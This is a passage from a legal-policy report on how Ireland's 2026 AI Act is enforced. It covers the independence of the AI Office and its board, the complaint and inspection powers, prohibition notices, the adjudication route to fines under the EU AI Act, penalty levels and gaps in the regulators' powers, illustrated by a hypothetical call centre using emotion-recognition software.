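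The Irish Act met part of this demand by making the Office a separate legal body that can own property, hire staff and go to court. Paul Murphy, an opposition member of the Dáil, thought this was not enough. In a debate on amendments to the Bill, he called the Office "subordinate to the Department of Enterprise" and argued that the government sees AI overwhelmingly as a business matter (Videoparlament, *Paul Murphy*). Rose Conway-Walsh, another member, supported the Bill but warned that the Office would need independence, staff and funding to be effective (Videoparlament, *Rose Conway-Walsh*).

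IHREC raised the more serious legal objection, telling the enterprise committee in May 2026 that ministerial control of the Office was inconsistent with the EU AI Act, which requires competent authorities to act independently and without bias. The government could now reply that this requirement does not apply to the Office, because the Bill dropped the market surveillance role that would have made it a competent authority. But the Office may still need that role to satisfy Article 70(2). If it were given the role, IHREC's objection would apply again, and more strongly, because section 11 protects only three listed tasks from ministerial direction and market surveillance is not one of them.

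Ministers have mostly replied by repeating that the Office is independent. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, called it a "strong, independent institution" in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Act's provisions are a better defence. The sectoral regulators, not the Office, decide whether to investigate a company, and the minister cannot use a direction under section 11 to stop them or to influence a fine. Murphy's description therefore goes too far on enforcement, but it fits the Office's budget, staffing and public role fairly well.

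Critics also object to one body both promoting AI and coordinating its oversight. The department has added to this concern by saying the Office's job is to "drive AI innovation and adoption", although section 9 mentions innovation and literacy, not adoption. Helping people understand AI is compatible with supervising it, but a body that measures its success by how many firms use AI has a reason to play down problems. In the government's favour, the EU AI Act also combines the two aims, notably in sandboxes, and Spain's AI agency supports innovation while having enforcement powers that the Irish Office lacks. The dual role is more likely to skew the Office's priorities than to make it play down problems. The minister can direct its promotional work but not its coordination, and both draw on the same budget, so a new campaign for AI in small businesses could take staff away from helping regulators.

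### The first months

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced the first chief executive, Paul Byrne, on 30 July 2026, and the Office came into existence the next day, according to IoD Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments*. Byrne is a career regulator, which suits a job that consists largely of persuading other regulators. He was most recently executive director of education, innovation and artificial intelligence at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and had earlier worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the authorities he now coordinates. The department quoted him as giving priority to the effective implementation of the EU AI Act.

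The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) announced the board's members on 5 August. The chair, Mary Doyle, is a former deputy secretary general, the second-highest rank in an Irish government department. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor, and Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing, had both served on the government's AI Advisory Council. Donal Rooney is an accountant who helped build up NAMA, the state agency that took over bad property loans after the financial crisis. Siobhan Noble holds a senior AI post at the fund services company Carne, and Alessandra Sala holds one at the image company Shutterstock.

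The seventh member, Michelle Kearney, works in the enterprise department and led the setting up of the Office. She probably knows more about its design than anyone else on the board, but her presence weakens the claim that the Office is independent of the department. Members must disclose a material interest and leave the meeting while the board discusses the matter, which should prevent a conflict of interest in decisions affecting Carne or Shutterstock. But that rule is about personal benefit, so it would probably not apply to Kearney when the board disagrees with her employer.

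By September the Office had a website with a contact form, to which the Data Protection Commission refers the public. The Act requires the Office to set up the register and submit a three-year strategy, including its use of resources, "as soon as practicable". Parliament can question Byrne about the Office's administration and spending, but he may not comment on the merits of government policy when he appears before its committees. Because the Office existed for only five months of 2026, section 40 lets it cover that period and all of 2027 in its first annual report, which would be due by the end of June 2028. The rules on high-risk uses will have applied for almost seven months by then.

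## From complaint to fine: how the Irish Act is enforced

If a call centre in Cork buys software that analyses agents' voices and tells managers who sounds bored or angry, both the employer and the software company could be in breach of the ban on emotion recognition at work. The ban covers selling such systems as well as using them, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Workplace Relations Commission would handle the case. It is still waiting for further powers, but the Irish Act already sets out a full procedure, from complaint to fine.

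### The complaint

The Oireachtas gave everyone the right to complain about a breach of the EU AI Act, so an agent, a trade union or a customer could start the case. If they write to the AI Office rather than the commission, the Office makes an initial assessment under section 61 and would normally pass the complaint on. If the software company also trained the general-purpose model behind its product, the Office could send the complaint to the European AI Office instead. Either way, it must tell the complainant in writing that it has forwarded the complaint.

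The commission then makes its own assessment. It can dismiss a complaint that is trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, or pass a complaint to another authority. It can also take no further action, and section 61 sets no grounds for that choice.

Complainants have few rights from this point on. Section 61 sets no deadline, does not oblige the authority to report the outcome and provides no appeal. A freedom of information request to the AI Office would rarely help, because section 139 opens only its general administrative records to such requests. A duty to tell complainants the result would have added little to the authorities' work. The government could reply that Article 85 of the EU AI Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account when they supervise the market, which section 61 also requires.

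An agent who reports their own employer has some protection, because section 62 applies Ireland's whistleblowing law, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, to such reports.

Until July 2026, complainants had no clearly designated Irish authority to receive complaints about banned AI practices. Shrishak (2025), in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*, told ministers that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties could not file a planned complaint about TikTok's recommender systems until the state named one. The Designation Regulations followed three weeks later, but as published in the Irish Statute Book they assign no authority to the bans as such. Complainants can go to the AI Office instead, which largely solves this problem.

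### Inspectors and their powers

If the commission takes up the complaint, it can send its inspectors, whom the Irish Act calls authorised officers. If they reasonably suspect that the call centre uses the software or keeps records about it, they can enter without a warrant, using reasonable force if necessary. They can then search the premises, copy files, remove equipment and demand passwords. To enter a home, they need the occupier's consent or a warrant from the District Court, the lowest Irish court, which could matter if the call centre's agents work remotely.

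Officers can also investigate the software company. Section 70 lets them obtain a sample of its product under a cover identity and test it, so they can see what the company sells to ordinary customers.

Section 58 gives authorities a separate right to see a provider's documentation and the data it used to train, validate and test a system. To obtain source code, they must make a reasoned request and meet the conditions in Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act. As Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) explains, one condition is that other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

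These rights of access apply to high-risk systems. The call centre's software may not count as one, since Annex III covers biometric systems only if the law permits their use. This probably makes little practical difference, because officers can demand records under section 70, which defines a record broadly enough to include algorithms, data and code.

People must answer an officer's reasonable questions, but prosecutors generally cannot use a compelled statement against the person who made it. Section 70 also forbids knowingly giving an officer false information. It makes obstruction a crime, but the penalty for giving false information is an administrative fine.

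### Stopping the software

The commission can stop the practice long before anyone decides on a fine. An officer who reasonably suspects a breach of the bans can serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect as soon as the employer receives it. It could require the call centre to disable the software and tell its agents about the notice. A second notice could make the software company withdraw the product from the market. If the employer ignores its notice, officers must take whatever steps they consider necessary to enforce it, and the commission can ask the High Court for an order.

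The contravention notice is a milder measure for breaches of other duties, such as those of deployers of high-risk systems. Officers cannot use it for a banned practice. The Irish Act also provides three measures against dangerous products.

| Measure | When it is available | Appeal | Effect during an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contravention notice (section 71) | Suspected breach of certain high-risk duties or the duties of openness | District Court, within 14 working days | Does not apply until the court confirms it |
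| Prohibition notice (72) | Suspected banned practice, or a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests | District Court, within 7 working days | Stays in force unless the court suspends it |
| Seizure and disposal (73) | The product appears to present a risk | District, Circuit or High Court, within 14 working days | Seizure stands unless suspended, but destruction waits |
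| Forfeiture order from the District Court (74) | The product endangers health and safety even when properly stored and used | Circuit Court | The District Court can delay the order |
| Content removal notice (75) | Serious risk, with no other effective way to eliminate it | High Court, within 14 working days | Stays in force unless the court suspends it |

The value of the product determines which court hears an appeal against seizure. According to Lynch and Davis, the District Court hears appeals for products worth up to €15,000, the Circuit Court for those worth up to €75,000, and the High Court for those worth more.

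Some of these powers suit physical goods better than software. Requiring proper storage makes little sense for a cloud service, and destroying one copy of a program achieves little. The content removal notice is more useful online, because it can require a company to remove material about a dangerous product or display a warning. If the company refuses, officers can have internet services restrict access to the site. In the call centre case, the prohibition notice would probably be enough.

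### The route to a fine

To seek a fine, an officer first serves a notice of suspected non-compliance, which sets out the suspected breach and the evidence and invites the employer to respond. If the officer no longer suspects a breach, the notice lapses. The commission can publish the notice on its website, without personal data, before anyone independent has reviewed the case. Publication would warn other workers about the software, but it could damage the reputation of a company that an adjudicator later clears.

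If the officer still believes that the employer broke the law, the commission can agree to refer the case to an adjudicator. The employer receives the case file and has at least 30 working days to make written submissions. The commission can remove commercially sensitive material from the file. The adjudicator can hold an oral hearing only if documents cannot resolve a dispute of fact, such as whether managers had switched on the emotion feature. Hearings are normally public, and both sides can cross-examine witnesses. If the dispute is about the law, for example whether detecting stress counts as a medical purpose, the adjudicator can refer the question to the High Court.

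The complainant is not a party to these proceedings. The adjudicator can ask the agent who complained for information, but under section 94 the agent would have to pay any expense of answering.

The adjudicator decides whether the employer more likely than not committed the breach (the "balance of probabilities" standard). If so, the adjudicator also sets the fine, after inviting both sides to comment on the amount. The commission then has 14 working days to adopt the finding. If it is not satisfied that a breach took place, it can decline, which ends the case. It must adopt a finding that clears the employer, and it cannot change the fine.

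Once the commission notifies the employer that it has adopted a finding of breach, section 104 bars the employer from telling anyone about the notice without the commission's permission until the commission publishes the finding on its website. The section makes no exception for lawyers or insurers, even though the employer has only 28 working days to appeal. Authorities will presumably let companies take legal advice, but breaking the ban carries up to five years in prison, so the Oireachtas should have written the exception into the Act.

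### The adjudicators

The enterprise minister sets the criteria for adjudicators, and the AI Office nominates people who meet them. The minister must appoint the nominees unless he considers that they fail the criteria or lack the necessary independence, and he decides how long each will serve. Only the government as a whole can remove an adjudicator, and only for ill health, serious misconduct, a serious conflict of interest or at least three months of unexplained inactivity. Inspectors cannot serve as adjudicators. The Office assigns cases in rotation from a numbered register, so an authority cannot choose an adjudicator likely to agree with it.

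The payment rules are less well designed, because adjudicators earn more from slow cases. The authority that brings a case pays the adjudicator a fixed daily rate, the same for every adjudicator, so the outcome does not affect the pay. But under section 119 the authority pays this rate for every working day from assignment until it receives the finding, including weeks when the adjudicator is only waiting for the employer's submissions.

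The arrangement also discourages poorer authorities from seeking fines. Matheson reports that the minister confirmed to the Seanad that they would have to rely on their existing budgets. Any fine goes to the Exchequer, the state's central fund, and each side pays its own legal costs in the adjudication, even if it wins. So the Workplace Relations Commission could spend heavily on a successful case and recover nothing.

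### Why a court has the last word

An employer can appeal to the High Court, which can annul the decision for a serious and significant error, a series of smaller errors that together amount to one, or unfair procedure. If the employer does not appeal, the commission must ask the High Court to confirm the decision. In this much narrower review, the court must accept the adjudicator's findings of fact and can refuse confirmation only for an obvious and fundamental error of law or a plainly excessive fine, which it can reduce. The fine takes effect only when the court confirms it, after which the commission can collect it like any other court debt.

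The Houses of the Oireachtas' explanatory memorandum justifies these arrangements on the grounds of fair procedures, independence and judicial oversight. The Irish constitution is probably another reason, although the memorandum does not mention it. The constitution reserves the administration of justice to the courts and allows other bodies only limited judicial powers, and a power to fine a company tens of millions of euro seems too great to count as limited. The EU AI Act also requires due process and an effective judicial remedy.

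These safeguards make the procedure slow. The periods for making submissions to the adjudicator, adopting the finding and appealing can add up to 72 working days (more than 14 weeks), not counting the investigation or the time the adjudicator and the court need for their own work. Even an inspector who opened a case on 31 July 2026 could hardly have obtained a confirmed fine by early December. The minister also had to set the criteria for adjudicators before the Office could nominate any.

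The length of the process is easier to defend than the number of points at which a case can quietly end. Without the consent of any independent person, the commission can take no action on the complaint, refuse to refer the case, withdraw it before a finding or decline to adopt the finding. A court protects companies from an overzealous regulator, but complainants have little protection from a timid one because few workers can afford to seek judicial review in the High Court.

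### How large a fine can be

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three maximum fines. For most companies, each maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Other listed duties, including most high-risk duties and the duties of openness | €15 million or 3% |
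| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or certifiers | €7.5 million or 1% |

If the call centre belongs to a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €140 million, because 7% of turnover is more than the fixed sum of €35 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 7% is only €14 million, so the maximum is €35 million, which is more than a sixth of its annual turnover.

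The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €700,000. EU law generally limits this group to firms with fewer than 250 staff and €50 million in turnover, so the maximum fine jumps from about €3.5 million for a firm just below the turnover limit to €35 million for one just above it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms, so the jump may now come at a higher turnover.

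Most fines will probably be well below the maximum. The adjudicator must make the fine effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and must consider factors such as how long the breach lasted, how serious it was and whether the company acted deliberately.

Authorities can also seek fines against public bodies, but only up to €1 million. That limit would apply to a county council running the call centre, whatever its budget. The low limit makes some sense, because such a fine mostly moves public money from one account to another, and a prohibition notice would do more to protect the council's staff.

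It is uncertain whether an adjudicator could fine the employer for using the software before 31 July 2026. The practice was already illegal, but Ireland had no penalty for it, and the Act's rules on fines do not deal with the point. An employer that stopped in June 2026 would have a good argument against any fine.

### Crimes

The offences under the Irish Act mostly concern people who hinder an investigation or reveal confidential information. Using a banned AI system is not in itself a crime under the Act.

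| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Obstructing an officer or refusing a request without a reasonable excuse; ignoring a content removal notice; destroying or hiding evidence from an adjudicator; misleading an adjudicator; revealing confidential information or an unpublished finding | €250,000 and five years in prison |
| Disobeying an adjudicator's direction; breaching the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act | €50,000 and five years |
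| Refusing to provide documentation, data or source code under section 58; ignoring a contravention or prohibition notice | €5,000 and six months |

Strangely, ignoring an order to stop a banned practice is among the least serious offences. The penalty would have little effect on a large employer, which has more to fear from the administrative fine and a High Court order. Managers may take the offence more seriously, because directors and other officers are personally liable if the company committed it with their consent or through their wilful neglect. A person or company that made all reasonable efforts to comply has a defence.

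### Regulators with a different procedure

Part 8 of the Irish Act brings breaches of the EU AI Act into the procedure that the Central Bank already uses against financial firms under the Central Bank Act 1942, in which it can hold an inquiry or settle with the firm. The Central Bank can impose the fines in Article 99 of the EU AI Act on top of its existing sanctions, but it does not use the inspection powers, adjudicators or criminal penalties described above. Financial firms already know this procedure, but different bodies could decide the cases of a bank and a call centre that commit the same breach.

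The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission also decides cases itself. Under Part 9, an officer investigates and writes a report, which must not recommend a fine. At least three members of the commission then decide whether there was a breach and how large the fine should be. A member who ordered the investigation cannot take part in the decision. The company has 28 days to appeal. If it does not, the Circuit Court must confirm the decision.

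Part 9 appears to contain a serious mistake. It lists the articles of the EU AI Act whose breach can lead to a fine from the consumer regulator. The list omits Article 5, which contains the bans, even though another provision of Part 9 sets the maximum fine for breaching that article. If a talking toy illegally manipulated children, the regulator could order it off the market with a prohibition notice but apparently could not fine the manufacturer. The government could correct this in the second Bill it has promised.

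Section 78 lists the eleven other regulators that can refer cases to an adjudicator. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment left out the paragraphs naming Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission when it brought the Act into operation, and gave no reason in its notice of the order. Both can still inspect companies and serve notices, but they cannot yet seek fines under the Irish Act. The omission does not explain why the Workplace Relations Commission believes it lacks powers, because the paragraph naming it is in force.

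The AI Office is not on the list either. Matheson reports that the minister planned to make it a market surveillance authority by order before 2 August 2026, which makes it more likely that the amending order of 31 July did so. Even with that status, the Office could not refer a case for a fine.

The gap matters most for the Data Protection Commission. It can fine organisations for misusing personal data under data protection law, which might also cover the call centre's software. But if a police force used a banned system, the commission could at present order it to stop but could not seek a fine under the EU AI Act.
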